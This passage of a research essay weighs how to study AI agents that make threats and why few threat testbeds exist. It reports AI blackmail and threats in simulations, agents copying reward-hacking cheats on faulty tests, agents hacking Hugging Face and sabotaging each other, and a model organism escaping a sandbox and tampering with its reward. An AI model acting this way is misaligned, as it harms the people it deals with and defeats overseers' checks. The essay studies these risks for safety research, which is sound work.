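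AI developers also differ from the officials of the 1960s, who were already looking for ways to put pressure on an enemy. Will Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how Claude threatened rivals, formed illegal cartels and refused refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. Anthropic traced this to business training and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. When it left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Anthropic treated the threats as a fault to remove, but a company whose negotiating agent made more money by threatening people would have less reason to do so.

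### Threats in training data

Language models learn from public text, including stories and reports about AI systems. If researchers publish thousands of transcripts in which an AI profits from making threats, a later model may learn to associate AI systems with making threats, and make them itself.

Anthropic has offered an explanation of this kind for Claude's blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that a gap in safety training was largely responsible, after also considering whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour or whether other training had generalised badly. At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, with no examples of an agent using tools such as email. In an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as it predicted an AI in that story would. Kutasov and colleagues think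 it most likely learned to predict this from science fiction.

In a test where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that the model drew on both what it had learned about Claude and a general idea of how AI systems behave.

They also trained models on invented stories about AI characters that behaved well. About 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these stories significantly reduced misbehaviour, although the stories weren't about blackmail. A larger set combined stories with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Training on this set reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

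These experiments show that text about AI can change how a model behaves, but they don't show that text about evil AI caused the blackmail. The researchers added good examples without adding or removing bad ones, and good examples might reduce blackmail whatever its original cause. The model could also have learned blackmail from crime fiction about people. Anthropic made a stronger claim in a post quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, saying that the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil".

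A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same text, adding transcripts of AI systems making threats for only one of them, and then give both the same safety training. Taylor proposes a similar experiment, varying how much of a model's early training text depicts spiteful people. Research on emergent misalignment is weaker evidence because researchers mostly train a finished model on a concentrated set of bad examples.

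The effect could depend heavily on how concentrated the negotiations are in the training data. If a testbed released 10,000 negotiations of 1,400 tokens each, they would total 14 million tokens, as many as the smaller set of stories. But Kutasov and colleagues trained their model on the stories in a separate stage, while these negotiations would make up about one token in 700,000 of a general training set of 10 trillion tokens. The negotiations would also be added to the many existing stories about murderous computers and the blackmail transcripts that researchers have already published.

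Safety training can apparently overcome much of this influence. Claude Opus 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in Anthropic's tests, although text portraying AI as evil was still common on the internet. Developers who do less safety training would have more reason to worry. So would anyone who trained a model specifically on examples of AI agents at work, because threat transcripts could make up a much larger share of the training data.

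Anderson discusses a real case in which OpenAI agents coordinated to hack the company Hugging Face. He thinks accounts of the attack will almost certainly enter future training data, but he doesn't expect them to have a large effect. He is more concerned about repeated incidents, since each would add to the text that the next generation of models learns from. By the same reasoning, a single testbed would probably have a small effect, and keeping full transcripts out of public collections could reduce it further.

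### Threats that agents copy from each other

Agents can also influence one another while they work, without any further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Agents had instructions not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could still pass by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

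In many experiments, the agents could open a record of their teammates' work, which labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. The table shows results for gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
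| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The effect varied between models. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

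Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours and nothing was labelled. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced the spread.

Cheating carried over to new tasks less reliably. When agents moved on to a second problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent of those that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32 per cent of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Cheating therefore seems to depend heavily on what is in an agent's current context.

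Vaid's experiments all involved programming, and most began with a cheat that Vaid had planted. Anderson reports that, outside the laboratory, some of the agents attacking Hugging Face justified continuing by noting that their peers were doing the same. But these agents had probably found the group's hidden message board because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it's unclear how much their peers changed them.

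Whether threats would spread in the same way depends partly on why the agents copied the cheat. Vaid suggests that the accepted label acted as permission, and that the record also showed agents a method that worked. Language models already know how to write a threat, so seeing one would teach them little, but it could still suggest that threats are allowed. Safety training may make models more resistant to that suggestion for blackmail than for cheating on a programming test.

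Threats also have a target, who can refuse, complain or retaliate. A threat that worked on one target may therefore fail on the next, whereas a cheat that passes the faulty test works every time. Carrying out a refused threat sets back the agent that made it, so agents might copy the threats but not carry them out, and targets would learn that most threats were bluffs.

Retaliation could discourage others from copying coercion, but it could also spread coercion if targets start making threats of their own. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude agents sharing a codebase conflicting goals, such as converting it to different programming languages. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware. The conflict over the code led them to do this without an example of coercion to copy.

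All of Vaid's agents were released models with fixed weights, so the results are mainly a warning about how companies deploy agents in teams. A threat-trained agent can't start this kind of spread from an isolated testbed, but it could if someone deployed it alongside other agents, or if its successful threats entered a memory that other agents read.

In a testbed where agents can see one another's negotiations, they may also copy each other's threats, and researchers may wrongly conclude that each agent learned to make threats from reward. Researchers could check by showing untrained agents a teammate's threat and separately varying whether the target paid and whether a manager approved. If approval increased threats even when the target had refused to pay, the agents would be responding to permission rather than to evidence that threats work.

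## Ways to study threats without training a threatener

A defence that holds against every threat in a fixed test may still fail against a threatener that changes its approach after each refusal. Suppose a target refuses 99 of every 100 kinds of threat but always gives in to the remaining one. A test that uses 20 kinds chosen at random has an 82 per cent chance of missing the weakness. A threatener that can keep trying will eventually find it, and will then use only that kind of threat. This is the main defensive reason for wanting capable threateners.

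A bargaining experiment suggests that the problem is real. In *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026), six language models bargained against GPT-5.2 while a search program repeatedly rewrote GPT-5.2's prompt, keeping the versions that earned the most. In one game, two players split 100 units and each needed 30 to break even, so a deal left 40 units of profit to share. The search raised GPT-5.2's average profit against each model from between 20 and 22 units to between 39 and 65. All six models then lost units on average, although they could have refused every offer and lost nothing.

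Wang and colleagues then used the same opponent to repair the targets. They showed each target model its worst episodes, had it summarise the mistakes as a short list of rules, and added the rules to its prompt. Targets that had lost between 2.4 and 25 on average against this opponent then made average profits of between 1.6 and 9.3. In preliminary tests, most of the repaired targets also did well against newly optimised opponents, though rules learned from one opponent might not work against the next.

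The opponent mostly used false urgency and invented rules rather than threats of harm, so the experiment is better evidence for testing against adaptive opponents in general than for building threateners. The experiment also produced its adaptive opponent without changing any model's weights.

### Surrogate goals

Some defences can be partly tested without a threatener. One is the surrogate goal, which is meant to draw threats away from what an agent's owner cares about. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of someone who fears death threats and so comes to care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist could then threaten to make the sphere. The target might still give in, but if she refuses, the worst result is that someone makes a useless metal sphere.

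*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical example. Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has told his agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can therefore threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and she follows through, she loses $100 but Bob's business is unharmed. Oesterheld and colleagues call the threat to advertise the "default threat" and the threat to burn money the "surrogate threat".

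A surrogate goal should make the agent neither harder nor easier to extort. Baumann argues that if the goal made threats less profitable, threateners might target the original goal to punish the agent for adopting the surrogate, and that if it made threats more profitable, it would encourage extortion. The surrogate goal should also have no effect when nobody is making a threat, which is why Baumann chose such an unlikely object. For example, Bob wouldn't want his agent to spend his money campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes.

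### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues compared four ways to make a language model respond to a surrogate threat as it would to the default one:

- **Simple prompt:** the prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** the researchers train the model to respond to each surrogate threat as it responded to the matching default threat.
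- **Three steps:** a program calls the model three times, first to detect a surrogate threat, then to rewrite it as the default threat, and finally to respond to the rewritten version.
- **Three steps with a trained translator:** the same, but with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

In the three-step method, the input to the last call does not include the threat to burn money. This matters because a model might refuse more often if its input showed that the user had nothing to lose.

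To test these methods, the researchers used GPT-4 to draft scenarios, then filtered and corrected them, leaving 101. In one, a fraudulent company presses a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The default threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of money. Each scenario also has a pointless version, such as a threat to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

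The models' ordinary behaviour made the test difficult. Some never gave in to any threat, so their responses to the two kinds of threat would have matched trivially. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore told the models to ignore empty or silly threats and to give in when refusing would cause overwhelming harm. These instructions partly determined how often the models gave in, so that rate is weak evidence of how they would respond to extortion in ordinary use.

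For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 responses to estimate *p*₀, the probability of giving in to the default threat before the change, and another 20 to estimate *p*₁, the probability of giving in to the surrogate threat after it. They measured success by the average of (*p*₁ − *p*₀)² across scenarios, where zero is a perfect match. Small samples inflate this average. If both probabilities were 50 per cent, sampling error alone would produce an average squared difference of 2 × 0.25/20 = 0.025, the same as a real gap of about 16 percentage points. The researchers subtracted an estimate of this error, so some of their scores fall slightly below zero.

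Fine-tuning gave the closest match, with the three-step method slightly behind. The simple prompt did much worse on every model. It also altered responses to default threats, which the other two methods left almost unchanged.

To look for side effects, the researchers wrote 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was threatening to burn it. The table shows roughly how much each method changed the model's probability of acting to save the money.

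| Method | Approximate change |
|---|---|
| Three steps | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Slightly over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | Over 10 points |

The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on tests of general ability, apparently because the model refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores held up. The other methods had little or no effect on these scores. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall because it handled threats nearly as well as fine-tuning did and had the fewest side effects.

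The models are old. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. GPT-3.5 also refused to rewrite so many threats that its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios. A current model might follow the simple prompt much better, which would weaken the case for the more elaborate methods.

### What written threats leave out

Alice exists only as text in these scenarios, so the experiment can't show whether she would believe that Bob's agent cares about burnt money, switch to the surrogate threat, change her demand after a refusal, or carry out the threat. Baumann considers her belief essential because threateners choose their threats according to what they think the target cares about.

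The measure of success, squared error, also doesn't show whether the agent gives in more or less often to threats to burn money than to threats to advertise, and Alice's choice of threat depends on that. Suppose Bob's departure from the market is worth $500 to her and she always carries out refused threats. If the agent gives in to 60 per cent of threats to advertise, each earns her 0.6 × 500 − 0.4 × 100 = $260 on average. If it gives in to 57 per cent of threats to burn money, each of those earns her $242, so she will keep threatening to advertise and the surrogate goal will give no protection. At 63 per cent, each would earn her $278 and she would switch, but the squared error is 0.0009 in both cases.

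Even a perfect match only makes Alice indifferent between the two threats. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to default threats, which would give Alice a reason to switch to the surrogate threat. But if she ignored the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence, Bob's agent would refuse more default threats than he wanted.

Alice might also make both threats at once to put more pressure on the agent. To address this, Baumann proposes a surrogate goal with no upper limit. If the target disliked large spheres more than small ones, an extortionist who wanted a bigger threat could threaten a bigger sphere. Studying whether extortionists would do this requires some kind of threatener.

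The target's choices are simplified too, since the agent can only give in or refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a real business might respond to the threat of negative advertisements by preparing positive ones, and that burning money has no obvious equivalent response. They suggest that later experiments measure how much other agents can extract from a target with each kind of threat.

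### Scripted threateners

A script could do some of this. For example, it could make both of Alice's threats many times, record how often the agent gave in to each, and from then on use whichever earned more. It would need about 4,200 trials of each threat to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing 57 from 60 per cent at the 5 per cent significance level. The script adapts to its target, but it learns only two averages, which would be useless for extorting anyone else.

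Researchers can also control exactly how often a script carries out its threats. One script could carry out every refused threat and another only half of them, with the same wording and demands, to show whether targets notice the difference. However, a script is limited to arguments its programmer thought of, so a target that resists it may still have the kind of weakness that Wang and colleagues' search uncovered.

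Writing the threats is difficult. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, asked paid workers and a version of GPT-3 to write scenarios with the structure of particular games. Only 34 per cent of the model's prisoner's dilemmas passed review, and the reviewing was unreliable, with a false positive rate as high as 85 per cent for that game. Today's models would probably do better.

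Chan and colleagues struggled to explain convincingly in their Ultimatum Game scenarios why a rejection would also leave the proposer with nothing, so they let the proposer keep the money. Threat scenarios pose a similar problem. The story must make clear that carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off, or the model may reasonably read the threat as a warning about something the other side wants to do anyway. Oesterheld and colleagues avoided this by stating the threatener's cost in dollars.

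### Prompted models as threateners

Existing language models can make arguments that a script can't. In Anthropic's blackmail tests, nobody asked the models for a threat, so the results concern how disposed the models were to make one. Researchers who want to know how well a model can coerce can instruct it to do so.

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, did this with agents that had tools for threatening and punishing one another. In one task, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. An agent instructed to coerce got its preferred time in 53.5 per cent of runs, compared with 2.7 per cent for an agent told to negotiate fairly. But 44.7 per cent of the coercive negotiations ended with no meeting, which was worse for both sides. These runs allowed fewer turns, which may have inflated that figure. Most of the breakdowns occurred when the target was Claude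 Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise where other targets conceded. The experiment therefore produced, without training a threatener, the kind of bargaining failure that conflict researchers want to study.

In other tasks, an agent asked a reviewing agent to approve something that the reviewer should reject. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every run. It's unclear how much the threats helped, because the agents almost always argued their case as well, and 42 per cent of the coercive runs contained a false claim. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made threats, but it and Kimi K2.6 each won approval in 18 per cent of runs. When reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they mentioned the coercion 80 per cent of the time and usually added that it hadn't affected their decision.

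The agents punished in 65 per cent of these runs but made conditional threats in 54 per cent, so at least a tenth of the runs included punishment without any conditional threat. Counting every harmful act as an executed threat would therefore overstate how much extortion took place.

Researchers can also use prompted models to study how a reputation develops. In the simulated nuclear crises of Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2 made 241 conditional threats and Claude made 34. Their opponents backed down about equally often, after 27 per cent of GPT-5.2's threats and 29 per cent of Claude's. But GPT-5.2 rarely followed through, and its opponents learned to discount what it said. Claude did escalate after its warnings, and its opponents came to take them seriously. The simulations can't show whether GPT-5.2 would have started to follow through if it had been rewarded for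 the concessions it won.

When a prompted threatener fails, the target may be robust, or the threatener may be unskilled or unwilling. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to play the coercive role in 95 per cent of the runs with a reviewer. A prompt search like Wang and colleagues' could make a willing model a stronger opponent, but it would also produce a short prompt that anyone with access to a similar model could copy.

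Large prompted studies can also add to the text from which later models might learn to make threats. Smith and colleagues collected more than 52,000 usable transcripts covering persuasion, deception and coercion, and released their code and data.

### Small policy networks

A small network that learns to make threats is a trained threatener, but it can't write to a victim. Researchers can use it to study how threats emerge, persist or disappear as the payoffs change. Scripts and prompted models are poorly suited to studying this.

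For example, researchers could add a surrogate threat to Clifton's game. Carrying it out would still cost the threatener 2 and lower the target agent's own reward by 10, but the target's owner would lose nothing. A penalty for backing down would give the threatener a reason to carry out both kinds of threat. The researchers could then make the target slightly more or less likely to give in to the surrogate threat and see how quickly the threatener changed its choice.

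This would test whether the incentives work and what effect small mismatches have, such as the one between 57 and 60 per cent. It would not show whether a language model would believe that a target cares about burnt money, because the network learns only from payoffs and does not assess plausibility.

### Model organisms

Two questions do seem to require training a language model to threaten: whether the training changes its behaviour in other situations, and how skilled it becomes at finding the point at which a target gives in. Researchers could study both in a model organism, which is a model deliberately given a harmful trait for study, and restrict who has access to it.

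Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model organism for a different trait. The company had found that some of its training environments let models earn reward by cheating. To see what would happen without its usual precautions, it trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 such environments. In later tests, the model broke out of a simulated sandbox, attacked simulated computer systems and tampered with its own reward function. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations.

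During these tests another language model simulated the results of every tool call, so an attack on a company's server produced only text. A threatener could use the same setup to send emails, receive replies and carry out its threats without reaching a real person, and the simulated victims could have different circumstances for it to discover. It would also acquire the skill extortionists want, so its weights would need strong protection. Inoculation prompting might limit how far the trait spread within the model, but limiting the spread matters less if nobody deploys the model.

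Restricted access can fail by accident. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after an outside evaluator left an internet connection open. The models had been told their environment was simulated, and they may have explained away evidence that it was real. A threatener could make the same mistake and extort a real company because it believed it was still playing a game.

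Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on a single layer of protection. It has since added monitoring that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It had already reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. These are general measures, and Anthropic did not specify in its post who could use the deliberately misaligned model. To cite restricted access as a safeguard for a threatener, a laboratory would need to say who had access, for how long, and what would happen to the weights afterwards.

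### The designs compared

No experiment has measured the three hazards across all of these designs, so the ratings below are judgements based on what each design produces.

| Design | What it can reveal | Misuse | Changes in a model's other behaviour | Making coercion more acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written or scripted threats | How targets respond to known threats | Very low | None in a threatener; some side effects if the target is fine-tuned | Very low |
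| Prompted model | How existing models threaten, punish and respond | Low, since the model is already available | None, since the weights stay the same | Low, but higher if many transcripts are published |
| Prompted model improved by search | Whether a defence survives an adaptive opponent | Moderate, since a successful prompt is easy to copy | None, since the weights stay the same | Low, but higher if many transcripts are published |
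| Small policy network | How payoffs lead agents to make and carry out threats | Very low | None outside the game | Very low |
| Model organism under restricted access | Whether threat training spreads, and how skilled a trained threatener becomes | Low while access holds; high if the weights leak | Possibly large in the model itself; little public exposure unless it is deployed or escapes | Low if transcripts stay private |

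## Why so few threat testbeds were built

Researchers could have built some of these designs years ago. One person with an ordinary computer could train a small network on the three-move threat game, which appears in the agenda Clifton published in January 2020. Whether researchers have neglected such work depends on what counts as a threat testbed.

### What researchers have built

A full testbed for learned threats needs four features: an agent can state a demand, its target can refuse, the threatener can then do harm at some loss to itself, and the agents learn from what happens. Each feature exists in some setting that researchers have built, but apparently no setting has all four.

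Researchers use Melting Pot, a large suite of games that DeepMind released in 2021, to test how trained reinforcement learning agents behave with unfamiliar partners. In some of the games, agents can use a turn to zap one another, but they can't send messages, so they can't state a demand.

In 2020, Jesse Clifton and Maxime Riché developed learning tit-for-tat, which resembles the scheme in Clifton's agenda for punishing departures from an agreed plan. According to the summary on the Center on Long-Term Risk's research page, agents using it cooperated with each other in two social dilemmas and punished defectors. But they enforced an agreement rather than a demand, and the designers wrote the rule for when to punish instead of letting the agents discover it.

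*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) comes closer to a clash of demands. It concerns games such as Bach or Stravinsky, where two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. In a March 2021 overview of this work, the Center on Long-Term Risk reported that LOLA agents from separate training runs often reached outcomes worse for both agents than some alternative. The same agents did not have this problem in the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate. An agent that insists on Bach hurts both players, but it can't announce its demand or choose a separate punishment.

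Several recent settings let language models state demands. In Welfare Diplomacy (2023), a variant of the board game Diplomacy, players exchange messages and earn points for resources that they don't spend on armies. A player can therefore demand territory and attack if refused, but it earns fewer points while it keeps the army it needs to do so. The models play from a prompt and aren't trained on the game.

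Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, gave one of four agents in a fishing simulation a prompt containing an explicit threat. The agent would catch 25 units every month, and if anyone opposed this, it would take everything left. A composite score for the health of the system fell from 100 to 20, but the monthly catch alone could have caused this. The agent took its 25 units whether or not anyone objected, and in a sample plan for a greedy agent that threatened nobody, the same catch emptied the fishery by the seventh round. The collapse therefore doesn't show how much damage the threat did or how often the agent carried it out.

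Another of their prompts produced something closer to deterrence. In one sample plan, the agent warns that it will take 40 units in every later round if anyone takes more than 8. Carrying out the threat would eventually ruin the fishery, but it would bring the punisher more fish at first. As with defection in the prisoner's dilemma, the agent has a reason to do this apart from punishing anyone.

The simulated nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence* include demands, refusals and harm that can provoke ruinous retaliation. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. Smith and colleagues gave their agents tools for filing damaging reports about the target or a named employee. In the tasks with a reviewer, they measured approval as the outcome, so a threatener lost no points by filing a report. In the scheduling task, a threatener could lose the meeting by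 holding out for a preferred time.

| Setting | Stated demand | Refusal | Harm that costs the threatener | Training in the setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melting Pot | No | No | In some games | Yes |
| Learning tit-for-tat | No | No | Punishment follows a written rule | Yes |
| Normative disagreement | No | Only by not coordinating | Not coordinating hurts both | Yes |
| Chang's bargaining networks | Only as an offer | Yes | Refusing until the deadline hurts both | Yes |
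| Welfare Diplomacy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kulshreshtha and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, eventually | No |
| *AI Arms and Influence* | Yes | Yes | Yes, through retaliation | No |
| Smith and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Only in scheduling | No |

Some settings train agents and others include real demands, but none of them does both. Researchers have therefore hardly studied how agents learn to make and carry out threats, though they have recently begun to study threats between AI systems. As recently as November 2026, Smith and colleagues believed that theirs was the first evaluation of coercion between agents as a separate capability. They also cite a forthcoming study of how language models distinguish threats from offers.

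### The Center on Long-Term Risk's changes of priority

The Center on Long-Term Risk was probably the organisation most likely to build a testbed for learned threats. It published Clifton's agenda, its stated purpose is to prevent conflicts that cause vast suffering, and its *Priority areas* (2020) listed multi-agent systems first.

For a time, the Center on Long-Term Risk seemed to be moving towards building threat testbeds. Its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* describes a plan to build a research field around bargaining between artificial learners. The organisation was assembling a repository of learning algorithms and environments because existing environments didn't capture the problems it cared about. It was also considering a separate machine learning laboratory for multi-agent safety.

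The March 2021 overview explains why the first experiments were about incompatible commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk argued that most real disputes have several outcomes that could count as cooperative, while the usual test games have only one. It listed as one cause of conflict differing beliefs about whether a threat is credible, since one side may then refuse and the other carry out the threat. It also planned to use adversarial training to search for cooperation failures and to study how AI systems might come to value harming others. Clifton doubted that the learning tit-for-tat algorithm had much practical use and valued it partly as a way for the two researchers to gain skills.

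Over the next two years, the Center published mostly theory, including work on commitments between transparent agents and on the conditions under which technical research could reduce conflict. Its next empirical agenda, in June 2024, was a plan to measure language models for traits such as spite and a tendency to make large threats. Taylor gave several reasons. Outside researchers were interested in the subject but had few approachable problems, and precise measurements would give them some. Other groups were already developing tests for dangerous capabilities. The work would also teach the Center's staff to run experiments on language models, a skill that would remain useful if priorities changed again.

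Taylor also acknowledged that nobody can simulate a high-stakes conflict between powerful AI systems well enough to check whether measurements made today predict what would happen in one. This difficulty applies to any threat testbed, so a researcher might spend a year building a threat game and learn little that applies outside it.

Priorities changed again in the Center on Long-Term Risk's plans for 2025. The Center wanted an "externally legible" agenda on language models that would help it collaborate with leading AI companies. Candidates included extended interactions between several agents, personas, and the use of AI for strategy research. The Center said it would choose based on tractability, fit with its team, and opportunities for collaboration.

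The Center on Long-Term Risk chose personas for its experiments. In its review of 2025, it explained that malicious personas would be an especially worrying alignment failure and that personas are a useful way to think about how training generalises. It also noted that emergent misalignment had attracted interest, including follow-up work by OpenAI and Anthropic.

Its conceptual work now concentrates on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave every party better off whatever their original strategies were. Examples include surrogate goals and agreements to simulate a war when talks fail and accept the result instead of fighting. In its 2026 agenda on the subject, the Center on Long-Term Risk says these schemes are attractive because the parties needn't agree on what is fair, and because some leave each side's bargaining power unchanged. The planned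 experiments test whether existing models understand such schemes or recommend commitments that would rule them out, which doesn't require training a model to make threats.

The Center's stated reasons for these changes concern tractability, skills, outside interest and the promise of the new subjects, and do not include the danger of building threatening agents.

### Caution about the hazards

No researcher or organisation appears to have publicly declined to build a threat testbed because of the hazards. If caution explained the gap, researchers who knew the hazards would avoid training threateners even when it was easy, and some would probably say why. Hammond and colleagues and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* both warned about dual use, but they also called for more research.

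The closest thing to a stated precaution is in the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda on safe Pareto improvements. The Center worries that efforts to keep AI systems from making hasty commitments could have harmful side effects, such as delaying helpful commitments. It gives this as one reason to study narrow failures of reasoning instead of broad patterns of bargaining. This concern is about changing how AI systems bargain, not about extortionists or the effects of training on threats.

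People rarely publish their reasons for not doing something, however, so silence is limited evidence against caution as a cause. Suppose one in five researchers who abandoned a testbed out of caution would say so publicly. The chance that none of five such researchers would have done so is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. With twenty, it falls to about 1 per cent. The silence is therefore evidence against widespread caution, but it doesn't rule out a few private decisions, which might be enough to explain the lack of testbeds in such a small field. The Center on Long-Term Risk also says that much of its research on when to intervene remains unpublished.

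A general reluctance to create harmful models can't be the main reason so few threat testbeds were built. Safety researchers regularly train models to write insecure code, give bad advice or cheat, and publish the results. Even the Center, whose researchers worry most about conflict between AI systems, has investigated whether training can make models spiteful. For reluctance to explain the shortage, researchers would need a specific objection to threats.

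Researchers seem to take some care over what they release. Smith and colleagues published their code and prompts but restricted access to the transcripts. They may have been concerned about misuse, or may just have wanted to know who is using the data. Kulshreshtha and colleagues included a short ethics statement saying that they wanted to understand weaknesses, not help anyone exploit them. They also printed the full threat prompt in an appendix.

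### Sparse reward

A second possibility is that researchers tried to train threateners and failed, because an agent seldom discovers that carrying out a threat benefits it. If so, we would expect to find failed attempts, as well as successful work in which the designers wrote the punishment rule themselves. Learning tit-for-tat fits the second expectation, though its designers had another good reason to write the rule by hand, which was to make punishment reliable.

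Failed attempts to build a threat testbed are hard to find, perhaps because researchers seldom publish them. But anyone trying to build one would soon have thought of giving the agent extra reward for carrying out threats, and nobody seems to have published that experiment either. Sparse reward explains why threats rarely appeared by accident in games built for other purposes, but not why so few people built games for threats. No researcher seems to have given it as a reason for the shortage.

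### Academic and funding incentives

Researchers studying cooperation can easily show success by reporting that the agents' combined score went up, which most readers will regard as progress. In research on coercion, the threatener's gain is the target's loss, and every threat carried out lowers the combined score. Researchers would find it awkward to present an algorithm that extorts 30 per cent more than the previous one as progress.

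Agents that learn to threaten may also seem a less interesting result than agents that learn to cooperate. Independent learners often end up in mutual defection, so agents that learn to cooperate have overcome a recognised problem. If researchers reward an agent for carrying out threats and it does so, a reviewer may reasonably ask what the researchers have learned. They would need a further finding, perhaps about how the behaviour spreads or how targets can resist it, which requires a larger and riskier project.

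This account is an inference, since no researcher seems to have said that they chose cooperation because it was easier to publish. If it is right, threats should appear mainly in papers that use them to support cooperation or to expose a weakness. Much of the literature fits this pattern. As early as 1996, *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* presented punishment and threats as a tool for designers who control only some of a system's agents and want the others to follow social rules. The paper on normative disagreement appeared at a workshop on cooperative AI. Kulshreshtha and colleagues present their threatening agent as a stress test.

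Still, researchers can publish results about successful coercion. Press and Dyson's extortionate strategies appeared in a leading scientific journal and inspired a large literature. Smith and colleagues thank their anonymous reviewers and area chair, so their study of coercion went through conference review. Incentives seem to affect how researchers present threats more than whether they can study them.

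The same is true of funding. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for grant proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, gives high priority to research on AI systems' behavioral tendencies, including conflict-prone traits such as vengefulness and spite. It invites experiments on how training produces these traits. A project that trained a model to make threats and then tested it for spite would fit the call well. The foundation and the Foresight Institute also supported the Center's unpublished work on spite.

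Some of the Cooperative AI Foundation's conditions would still make a new threat game harder to fund. The foundation often prefers established benchmarks where a suitable one exists, and none exists for learned threats. It accepts proposals that use multi-agent reinforcement learning, but applicants must explain why the results should apply to advanced agents in complex settings. This is hard to argue for a small network with three moves. A testbed for language models would meet this condition more easily but would also be more hazardous.

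### Few researchers and little money

If few threat testbeds were built because the field was too small, many other obvious experiments should be missing too. In 2021 the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote that hardly anyone else was doing technical work to prevent the kinds of misalignment that lead to large amounts of suffering. It also said that few people knew both AI safety and the relevant research on multi-agent systems.

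The Center on Long-Term Risk was small. It had about ten full-time-equivalent staff at the end of 2020, and its 2021 budget of $1.83 million was meant to pay for 13.7. The staff also worked on malevolence, grants, community building and administration. The Center's reserves would have lasted about six and a half months. It had also decided to produce example research on bargaining before giving out many grants for it, so outside researchers had little prospect of being paid to build a threat testbed in the meantime.

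Staff changes made the work harder to continue. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, seven months before Taylor left. The Center had hoped to hire three researchers that year, but its annual review mentions only one new member of the empirical team. For 2026 it sought a further $400,000, partly to hire one to three empirical researchers.

Researchers' time was in shorter supply than computing power. A small threat game costs almost nothing to run. Even Smith and colleagues, whose main experiments used about 2.6 billion input tokens, ran them from laptops by paying for access to existing models. With so few people, a project could go undone for years simply because everyone qualified to do it was busy with other work. The Center's documents record the shortages and departures, but the link to threat testbeds is an inference.

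### The move to language models

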